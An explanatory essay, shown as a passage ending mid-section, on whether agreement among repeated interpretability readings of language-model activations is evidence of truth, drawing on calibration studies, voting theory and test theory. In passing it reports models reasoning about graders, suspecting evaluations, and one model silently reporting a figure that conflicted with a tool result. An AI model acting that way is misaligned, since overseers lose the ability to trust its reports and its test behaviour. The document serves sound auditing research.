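# Agreement among repeated readings as evidence that a neural interpretation is right

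## Reading activations in words, and what repeating a reading can mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector for each token position, a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation encodes information about the text up to that point, and the model's next word depends on it. The vector contains thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what information they encode by looking at them.

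Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers stand for. Many of its tools return scores or lists of single words, but some newer ones are language models that turn an activation into ordinary sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. The model being inspected is the target model, and a reading is one text that a reader produces for one activation.

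Developers already rely on readings, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes their use in audits before a model's release as common. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used readings to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in the readings that Claude took its task for a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Such claims can't be checked against known answers, but anyone can easily run the reader again and see whether the same claim appears. How strongly a repeated claim counts as evidence depends on how the reader produces its text and on what exactly the second run repeats.

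### The natural language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the first of the two main kinds of reader, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original activation, the text must have carried information about it.

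The verbalizer uses a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector and contains one special token as a placeholder for it. The software scales the activation to a standard length and puts it in that token's place. The verbalizer then writes its reading one token at a time. The reconstructor is the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the reading inside another short prompt. Its final internal state is still the wrong vector because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the layer has just processed a prompt containing a description. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication and a shift) converts that state into a guess at the original activation.

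Training has two stages. The verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, which was never trained to read an activation in place of a word, and at first it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the first stage to give the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the passage up to the cut. They asked Claude for the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, so each summary is a guess, made from the text alone, at what the activation might hold. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through all later training. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are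 natural language autoencoders* examined how far their content persists by using deliberately false guesses in the warm start.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, no summaries are needed. For an activation *h* the verbalizer samples a group of candidate texts. The reconstructor, AR, turns each text *z* into a vector, and the text earns the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is higher the closer the rebuilt vector lies to the original. Training makes the texts that beat their group's average more probable. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary regression on the same texts, and a penalty for straying too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps to keep the output in intelligible English. The reward contains no comparison between the text and the passage behind the activation. Nor does it compare one reading of an activation with another. Two texts that contradict each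 other earn the same reward if the reconstructor maps both equally close to *h*, so training leaves room for readings that disagree.

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always predicting the mean. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A score of 0 means no improvement over predicting the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after a typical warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the recipe on three open models and reached about 0.75, so the recipe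 itself replicates well.

### The activation oracle

An activation oracle takes a question along with the activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The person who wants an answer collects one or more activations from the target model and writes a prompt for the oracle. The prompt gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder token for each activation (a question mark, in practice), then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle begins to process this prompt in the normal way. At its layer 1 the software adds the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder:

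h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector takes its direction from the target model and its length from the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting *h*, as earlier work had done, but at this layer the vectors then grew about 100,000-fold during training. The NLA also starts by rescaling every activation to a fixed length. Both kinds of reader therefore lose any information encoded in an activation's length, and more readings cannot recover it.

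The oracle is trained on about a million questions with known answers, rather than on reconstruction like the NLA. About 600,000 of them ask for the tokens just before or just after the activation. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are about a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This variety is meant to help the oracle answer questions that have no known answer.

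Being able to ask the oracle a question is convenient, but the question also gives it information besides the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted claim is stronger evidence because an oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker can produce a plausible guess from the question alone. Ten "yes" answers to that question and ten NLA readings that happen to mention Russian would have the same agreement rate (the share of readings with the same answer), but they would not be equally strong evidence.

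### Why two readings of one activation differ

Both kinds of reader generate text by sampling. At each step, the reader computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text, which the reader uses to compute the next probabilities.

Suppose the target model has processed the words "The judge turned to the witness and", and the activation comes from the last of them. The verbalizer has written "A scene from a" and now gives "courtroom" a probability of 0.6, "crime" 0.3 and "television" 0.1. On the first run it draws "courtroom", and the reading becomes "A scene from a courtroom transcript, in which the judge is about to ask a question." On the second run it draws "crime", and the reading becomes "A scene from a crime novel, in which Judge Harris is about to address the witness."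 The activation was identical in both runs. The readings differ because the verbalizer drew a different word and then continued the text to fit it. The name "Judge Harris" suits a novel but isn't in the passage, and a false detail of this kind is called a confabulation. Both readings do have a judge who is about to speak, and people look for this kind of overlap when they sample again.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample at T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the chance of "courtroom" in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.78, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.47. The share of readings that contain the word changes too, even though the activation and the reader stay the same. Torrielli,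 Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that higher temperatures made real oracles' answers more varied and lowered their agreement.

As the temperature T approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used it to produce about 4.7 million readings, one for each token position, and the choice makes sense at that scale. But resampling at this setting would produce the same text every time, and the 100 percent agreement rate would result only from the setting. An agreement rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the temperature is reported with it.

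### Six kinds of repetition

People who report that a reading "came back" may have used any of several procedures. The table lists what each one keeps and what it changes.

| Procedure | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one activation | Activation, reader, prompt | Random draws |
| Reading adjacent tokens | Passage, reader, prompt | Activation, random draws |
| Rewording the question | Activation, oracle | Wording, and usually the draws |
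| Retraining from another seed | Activation, training recipe and data | The reader's learned weights |
| Using a different method | Activation | The reader's design and training |
| Having several coders judge | The reading | The person or model that sorts it |

Resampling changes the least. Torrielli and colleagues ask an oracle the same question twenty times, reduce each answer to one word, and take the share of the most frequent word as the agreement rate. In one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues give ten sampled answers to an auditing agent, another language model, which forms its own hypothesis from them instead of counting. Counting is easy when each answer is a single word, but with paragraphs from an NLA, someone first has to decide which answers count as the same. The two courtroom readings above agree on "concerns the law" but disagree on "is fiction", so a researcher can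 raise the agreement rate by choosing broader categories.

Adjacent tokens provide new activations, but the target model has already processed most of the same passage, so neighbouring vectors have much in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs across positions. A claim that fails to recur is harder to interpret, because the target model's state may have changed from one token to the next. Bazzani and Mossing found examples of both patterns. When a model had made up a fact, readings from anywhere in the made-up stretch were about equally likely to mention it. In models trained to keep a secret word, readings mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so low agreement across positions would be a poor reason to dismiss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't require recurrence when they measure whether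 Claude takes a situation to be a test. They read fifty random tokens of a response and flag the whole transcript if even one reading qualifies, a rule they call arbitrary.

Only oracles can be given a reworded prompt, since an NLA's prompt never changes. In one set of classification tests, Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle about each item in three wordings, drawn at random from a stock of paraphrases. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings shifted test scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. One of their pairs was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second wording contains a hypothesis, so some of the oracle's apparent instability may come from asking it a different question.

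Retraining tests whether a result comes from the training method or from one lucky run. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so training on the same data with a new seed produces a reader with different weights. Bazzani and Mossing trained every NLA variant with three seeds and report the spread between them. On their test for made-up facts, they found "very large seed noise" and chose not to use the test to compare variants. Resampling only one of the three readers, however many times, would not have revealed this variation.

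Repeating a reading with a different method changes more than repeating it with a new seed. Denamganaï gives the same activations to an NLA, an activation oracle and the logit lens. The logit lens needs no training. It treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's and lists the words the model would then be most likely to write. But the NLA and the oracle are both fine-tuned versions of the target model, and all three methods start from one vector at one layer.

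Finally, a coder is a person or model that sorts readings into categories, such as "mentions being tested" and "does not", without using the activation. In the NLA paper, two authors sorted 186 readings by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97 percent of them. This is good evidence that the category is clear and the grader follows it, but it isn't evidence about whether the readings were true of Claude.

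### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale shows what is at stake. Suppose it always reads two kilograms too heavy. A woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times and sees 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable: repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. As a measure of her weight it is not valid, because validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. One can write each measurement as

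measurement = true value + bias + noise

where the bias is the same every time and the noise changes from one attempt to the next. Averaging *n* measurements shrinks the typical size of independent noise by a factor of √n and leaves the bias exactly where it was. The ten results can reveal noise, because noise makes them differ from each other. They cannot reveal the two kilograms.

The kinds of repetition above have rough counterparts here. Stepping on the scale again is resampling, asking a friend to read the same dial is adding a coder, and buying a second scale from the same factory is something like retraining from another seed. If the factory set all its scales two kilograms high, only a scale of another make would reveal the error. The faulty scale would still be valid for measuring changes in the woman's weight, though not the weight itself, since it would show a loss of three kilograms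 if she lost three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim this more modest validity for their measure of whether Claude suspects a test. They use it to compare conditions and warn that a figure of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

It is less obvious what the true value would be for a reading in words. Anyone can check claims about the input text against it, but the text does not settle claims about the target model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. A high FVE does not settle them either. Denamganaï proves that a consistent change of vocabulary leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. For example, a hypothetical NLA could write "mouse" wherever it should write "rabbit" and the reverse, with a reconstructor that swaps the words back before it starts. A person who took the English at face value would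 be wrong every time, yet the FVE would not change. The agreement rate would not change either, since readings that matched before the swap would still match after it, so neither score can rule out such a swap. Denamganaï looked for private conventions in two released NLAs and found signs of them in only one.

There are three positions on what agreement among repeated readings shows. The first is that a claim recurring across readings is more likely to be true, because what the activation encodes should shape every reading, while invented details vary from one reading to the next. The second is that agreement shows only that the reader is consistent, because a reader with a built-in error will repeat it as reliably as it would a truth. The third is that agreement is evidence of truth when it comes from methods different enough that they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

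## The case that agreement is evidence of truth

The first position rests on an argument much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how often a jury that votes by majority reaches the right verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each juror is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd number *n* of jurors, the majority is right with probability

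P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. Take *p* = 0.6. With three jurors, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 65 percent of the time. With 11 jurors the figure is 75 percent, and with 101 it is 98 percent. If *p* is 0.4 the formula works in reverse, and a majority of 101 jurors is right only 2 percent of the time.

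Someone who resamples a reader can see how the votes split and wants to know how likely the larger side is to be right. Under Condorcet's assumptions, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a single reading is right, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Suppose that eight readings out of ten describe a passage as fiction. If *p* is 0.6, the margin of six multiplies the odds that it is fiction by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 92 percent. A split of six to four would raise it only to 69 percent. A wide margin among ten readings is therefore good evidence, even when each reading alone is little better than a coin toss.

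Most questions about an activation have more than two possible answers, which strengthens the case for trusting agreement. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a model that is right only 30 percent of the time can still get the right answer by vote if its wrong answers are all different. If a reader names the right word with probability 0.3 and each of fourteen wrong words with probability 0.05, the right word should appear about six times in twenty readings. Any particular wrong word would appear six or more times in only about one in 3,000 sets of twenty readings. People who trust a recurring claim are relying on something like this tendency for wrong answers to be spread across many options.

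Wang and colleagues introduced voting to language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They sampled many chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent with one chain to 74.4 percent with forty.

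Later results support this case less clearly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that an uncertain model scatters its answers and so agreement is evidence of correctness, but cites work in which agreement tracked correctness only weakly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on hard science problems, and found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of them. If a model's most probable answer to a problem is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote, as Condorcet's formula predicts when *p* is below one half. So the theory supports trusting agreement only where the right answer is usually the one the reader is most likely to give.

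### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Condorcet's formula requires a value for *p*, which nobody knows in advance for a reader. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate it from agreement. They were working on a problem in medicine, where several clinicians may record different findings for the same patient and there is no record of the correct one.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Three coders answer the same yes-or-no questions, and coder *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* whichever answer is true. Coders 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

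A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coder who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂. The other two pairs give equations of the same form, and together the three equations can be solved:

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose that coders 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the questions, coders 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and coders 2 and 3 on 62 percent. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and coder 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for coder 2 and 70 percent for coder 3. None of this requires knowing the correct answers. The equations fit equally well if the three are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, so one has to assume the coders do better than guessing.

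Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of categories and gives each coder a separate error rate for each category. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate every coder's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the better coders, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

The boldest version of the first position applies this reasoning to a single reader. Two samples from the same reader have the same accuracy, so c² = 2A − 1. If they agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions, the reader should be right on 90 percent of them. This holds only if errors are independent given the right answer, so that an error in one sample doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Otherwise, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns, extra votes can add up to a confident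 shared error. Finding out how closely agreement follows accuracy in real readers therefore requires experiments on questions with known answers.

### Twenty answers about a secret word

Torrielli and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, using a game that Karvonen and colleagues had used to test their oracles. For each of twenty words, such as "moon" or "salt", a copy of the target model was fine-tuned to give hints about the word but never write it. This copy processes a user's message such as "Hint me". The oracle then receives the activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Twenty words, 100 messages and three wordings of the question make 6,000 samples for each oracle and each method.

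The game suits the purpose well. Grading needs no human or model judge. The message never contains the secret, so an oracle that only reconstructs the text near the activation, a shortcut called text inversion, will answer incorrectly. Without the activations, the oracle would receive the same input for all twenty words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an answer. One is the agreement rate among twenty sampled answers. They judged the five with two measures. The first is the expected calibration error (ECE), which tests whether a confidence can be taken at face value. It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between confidence and accuracy:

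ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. If the answers in a bin have an average agreement of 85 percent but only 60 percent of them are right, the bin's gap is 0.25. A perfect score is 0.

The second measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless confidence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Both measures are necessary because a confidence can have low calibration error and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, the oracle for the model Gemma-2-9B is right about 22 percent of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 22 percent would produce almost no calibration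 error but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The table gives the calibration error and then the AUROC for each method. The agreement rates come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among twenty answers | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
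| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Choice among the twenty candidate words | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

On all four oracles, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right. With Gemma-3-27B, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one in about 89% of random pairs. This strongly supports the first position. The contrast with the third row strengthens the case, because asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when its answer was wrong.

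The token probability in the second row separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement does, and it needs one answer instead of twenty. But it is a less dependable guide to the actual chance of being right, because an oracle can give the same answer in many forms, such as "moon" or "The word is moon". The token probability covers only one of these forms, while agreement counts them all together. The method in the last row does better than both because the oracle has to choose from a list of the twenty possible secrets, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

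For all four oracles, the most frequent of twenty sampled answers was about as accurate as a single answer from greedy decoding. On Qwen3-8B, the most frequent answer was right 28.5 percent of the time with three samples and 40.2 percent with twenty, while the greedy answer was right 41.4 percent of the time. The improvement with more samples resembles Condorcet's effect, but it comes from getting closer to the oracle's most probable answer, which greedy decoding roughly finds in one attempt. Agreement among the twenty answers does help indicate which of these most probable answers to trust.

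### Temperature sets the number

Changing the temperature can give the same oracle almost any agreement rate. On Qwen3-8B at T = 0.3, the most frequent answer was right 42 percent of the time and the calibration error was 0.334. At T = 1.0, it was right 40 percent of the time and the calibration error was 0.057. Accuracy hardly changed, but at the lower temperature the oracle repeated itself far more often than it was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle was right 22 percent of the time at both temperatures, but its calibration error was 0.613 at T = 0.3 and 0.177 at T = 1.0.

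An agreement rate estimates how likely the next sample is to repeat the most common answer. It is a good estimate of the chance that the answer is true only if those two probabilities match. Adjusting the temperature brings them together, but the best value differs by oracle: 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. The same agreement rate, such as eight readings out of ten, can therefore correspond to different chances of being true, even for two oracles that received the same training.

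Temperature affects the ranking of answers less than it affects calibration. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, the calibration error on Qwen3-8B fell by a factor of almost six, while the AUROC rose only from 0.784 to 0.829. Someone deciding which of an oracle's claims to check first can therefore use agreement without tuning anything. Very low temperatures still worsen the ranking somewhat, and on Gemma-2-9B the AUROC was only 0.617 at T = 0.3.

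Torrielli and colleagues turn agreement into a probability by choosing the temperature at which average agreement on a few known secret words equals accuracy on those words. Tuning on five words comes close to the best possible setting. On the remaining words, the error averaged 0.124 for Gemma-3-27B, against 0.117 at the best temperature. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.075, slightly worse than the 0.057 at the default of 1.0, which was already the best setting. Each word has its own fine-tuned model and 300 samples, so tuning on five words uses about 1,500 answers whose correctness is known.

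Calibration also transfers imperfectly between words. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers fitted four standard correction curves to the agreement rates at T = 1.0. The curves cut the error from 0.067 to less than half that when they were fitted on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half. But three of the four raised the error, from 0.061 to about 0.094, when they were fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten. A curve that suits "moon" may be wrong for "song" because the words differ greatly in difficulty.

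### Wrong answers with high agreement

The appendices of the same paper include clear cases of agreement on a wrong answer. In one experiment, Torrielli and colleagues used a sampling method that raises the probability of a whole answer to a power, which further favours the most probable answers. At a power of 8, all ten runs ended on the greedy answer, whether it was right or wrong. The Gemma-2-9B oracle was right 22 percent of the time under this method, with a calibration error of 0.722 and an AUROC of 0.546. Most answers were therefore wrong despite near-total agreement, and the level of agreement barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

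Ordinary sampling also produced failures. At T = 1.0, the Gemma-2-9B oracle's most frequent answer was wrong in all 300 samples for "wave" and all 300 for "song", so any agreement it reached about those two models was on a wrong answer. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy ranged from 12 percent for "rock" to 83 percent for "moon".

The high AUROCs come from a task in which agreement mostly had to separate correct answers from generic ones, which matters for how far the result extends. On Qwen3-8B, 98 percent of the wrong greedy answers contained none of the twenty secret words, and on the other three oracles 100 percent did not. The oracle had usually written something generic such as "secret", "password" or "yes", often a word from its own question. A person could reject many of these on sight, without checking for agreement. An auditor would find it harder to catch an oracle that repeatedly gives a specific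 and plausible wrong answer, such as "ship" when the secret is "moon", but that almost never happened here.

Low agreement is weak evidence that a claim is false. In 44 to 64 percent of samples at T = 1.0, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty answers contained the secret word. When the oracle had to choose from the list of candidates in these cases, it picked the right word 23 to 30 percent of the time, several times the rate expected from guessing. Information about the word was therefore still available to the oracle.

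### Keeping only the answers that agree

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used agreement to filter answers on the same secret-word task. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. The oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time without the filter, and 94.3 percent of the time on the 19.4 percent of items that the filter kept.

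Out of every 1,000 items, the filter keeps 194, of which about 183 are right and 11 are wrong. The odds of being right rise from roughly even to more than 16 to 1. Few checks that take so little compute do as well, and this one requires no further training. Bauer and colleagues recommend it to anyone who uses an oracle to find specific facts.

The filter also discards right answers. If 466 of the 1,000 answers were right to begin with, about 283 of them, or six in ten, are among the 806 items it discards. A stricter threshold raises precision but discards more, and a looser one does the reverse. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. A researcher who wants a few solid leads from a large model can accept losing most of the true claims, but an auditor who must not miss a hidden objective can't, because the filter would discard a true claim on which only five of ten readings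 agreed.

Eleven of the answers that passed the filter, about one in eighteen, were still wrong, although at least eight of ten samples had agreed on each. That error rate is low enough for generating hypotheses but too high for deciding that a model is safe. The rate is also specific to this oracle at this temperature, for the reasons that Torrielli and colleagues' results show.

Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling many NLA readings of the same activation, finding the topics on which they agree, and using those topics as the correct answers when training new oracles. If agreement is evidence of truth, this is an easy way to get answers to questions that nobody could otherwise label. But the new oracles would also learn any errors on which the readings agree.

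### Claims that recur from token to token

The evidence so far comes from oracles whose answers reduce to one word. NLA readings are paragraphs with many claims each, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how claims recur across them. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of ordinary passages. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted every claim that could be checked against the passage, judged whether it was true, and rated how specific it was. The researchers counted how many of the earlier readings contained each claim from the final token's reading, and found that claims that recurred were more often true.

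They also found that the text supported a reading's broad themes more often than its specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the theme might be records of the Joseon dynasty, while a detail might be a person's name (Jungjong) or a supposed phrase from the text. The false details were rarely random. One reading mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle of that dynasty which the passage didn't name.

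In their audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read for themes and give a specific claim more weight when it recurs. This worked well for early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered an English message in another language. In five such transcripts, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, readings repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the readings were not just mentioning languages in general. The pattern led the researchers to suspect a flaw in the training data that nobody had known about. They later found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.

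The researchers also treat a claim's failure to recur as evidence against it. In another transcript, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Readings referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point rather than planned to deceive. This inference is weaker than the one about languages, because a true claim can appear at only a few positions, as Bazzani and Mossing's secret-word models show.

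### Vague claims recur more easily

Vagueness could explain the finding that recurring claims are more often true, without any direct link between recurrence and truth. A vague claim is easy to repeat, because many different readings can count as making it, and easy to get right, because it fits many different passages.

We can illustrate how large this effect could be with invented numbers. Suppose a set of readings contains 50 themes, of which 80 percent are true and 80 percent recur, and 50 details, of which 20 percent are true and 20 percent recur. Suppose too that recurrence is independent of truth within each group.

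| | Recurring claims | True among them | Non-recurring claims | True among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Details | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All claims | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Across all types of claim, those that recur are true more than twice as often as those that don't. But 20 percent of details are true whether or not they recur, so recurrence is no further evidence for a claim already known to be a detail.

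Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the effects of recurrence and specificity separately but don't compare true and false claims of the same specificity, so their result can't rule out this explanation. They recorded each claim's specificity, verdict and number of recurrences, so the comparison would need no new experiment. For now, the result is good evidence that recurring claims are safer overall, but much weaker evidence that recurring names or quotations are safer too.

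Training experiments give a reason to take the problem seriously. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones when training their NLAs. When they did this throughout training, the readings became vague and full of hedges, so they now do it only in a short final phase. Apparently the verbalizer could avoid false claims more easily by making safer ones than by getting more details right. Conversely, Bauer and colleagues found that when new training data made oracles' answers more specific, false details at first became more common, which they attribute to the extra specificity.

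Part of the pattern may still reflect what activations contain. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that look for one kind of information in an activation, on the activations behind a released NLA. After a correction for guessing, the probes recovered the gist of a passage about 18 percent of the time and specific facts about 6 percent of the time. Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims in the readings one by one, and the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2 percent of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some real dependence. If activations encode gist better than details, themes should recur and be true for the reason the first position gives. Agreement would then be weakest as evidence for details.

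A fairer test would compare equally specific claims, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* comes close to doing so. It applies NLAs to three versions of a model, each concealing a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three receive the same prompt, so only the activations differ at the prompt's positions. The model's own secret word appeared in readings at 12 to 25 percent of those positions, and another version's word at 2.8 percent at most. "Moon" is no vaguer than "ship", yet the true word came up at least four times as often as a false one. This is the best evidence that recurrence can point to the truth of a specific claim. A fixed threshold would still be misleading, because the true word was absent from at least three readings in four and a majority rule would have rejected it every time.

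Whether a ratio of four makes a recurring claim more likely true than not depends on how many claims are false to begin with. Lek and colleagues checked the claims in readings from four released NLAs against the source text. The share without support ranged from 76 percent for Gemma-3-27B to 93 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, including claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. To be more likely true than not, a recurring claim would need a ratio of about 3.2 for the Gemma model and about 12.5 for the Qwen model. If the ratio for secret words held for claims in general, it would be high enough for Gemma but not for Qwen.

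All these results depend on answers that the researchers could look up. The makers of the secret-word models chose the words, and researchers could check the passage for a mention of Jungjong and find the faulty training data. Torrielli and colleagues also needed known words to choose a temperature at which agreement could serve as a probability. An auditor whose ten readings all indicate that a model suspects it is being tested has no known answer to check them against.

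## The case that agreement shows only reliability

Suppose that ten readings of one activation all indicate that the target model suspects a test. On the second position, this agreement shows only that the reader usually produces this claim from this activation, and would probably produce it again on an eleventh run. Further runs cannot show whether the target model suspects anything. This reasoning comes mostly from psychology and the social sciences, where researchers have spent more than a century measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.

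### Truth, systematic error and random error

Astronomers ran into the problem before psychologists did. They timed the passage of stars by eye and ear, and in 1796 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook for inaccurate timings. Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that Kinnebrook's times came to differ from Maskelyne's by half a second and later by almost a second. Friedrich Bessel later found a systematic difference between almost any two observers. An observer whose times are all late cannot discover this by timing more stars, and the difference between Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's times did not show which of them was wrong.

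Classical test theory, which began with the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is a theory of errors in measurement. Spearman separated "regular" errors, which recur, from "accidental" ones, which change from one attempt to the next. The same split works for readings in words once a number stands in for the words. Choose one claim, such as "the target model takes this prompt for a test". Let *t* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let *x* be 1 if a particular reading makes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, let *q* be the probability that the reader makes the claim when it receives this activation. Then

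x = t + (q − t) + (x − q)

The extra terms cancel, so the equation holds for any reading. The first term is the truth. The second is the systematic error, which corresponds to the bathroom scale's bias, and the third is the random error, which corresponds to the scale's noise.

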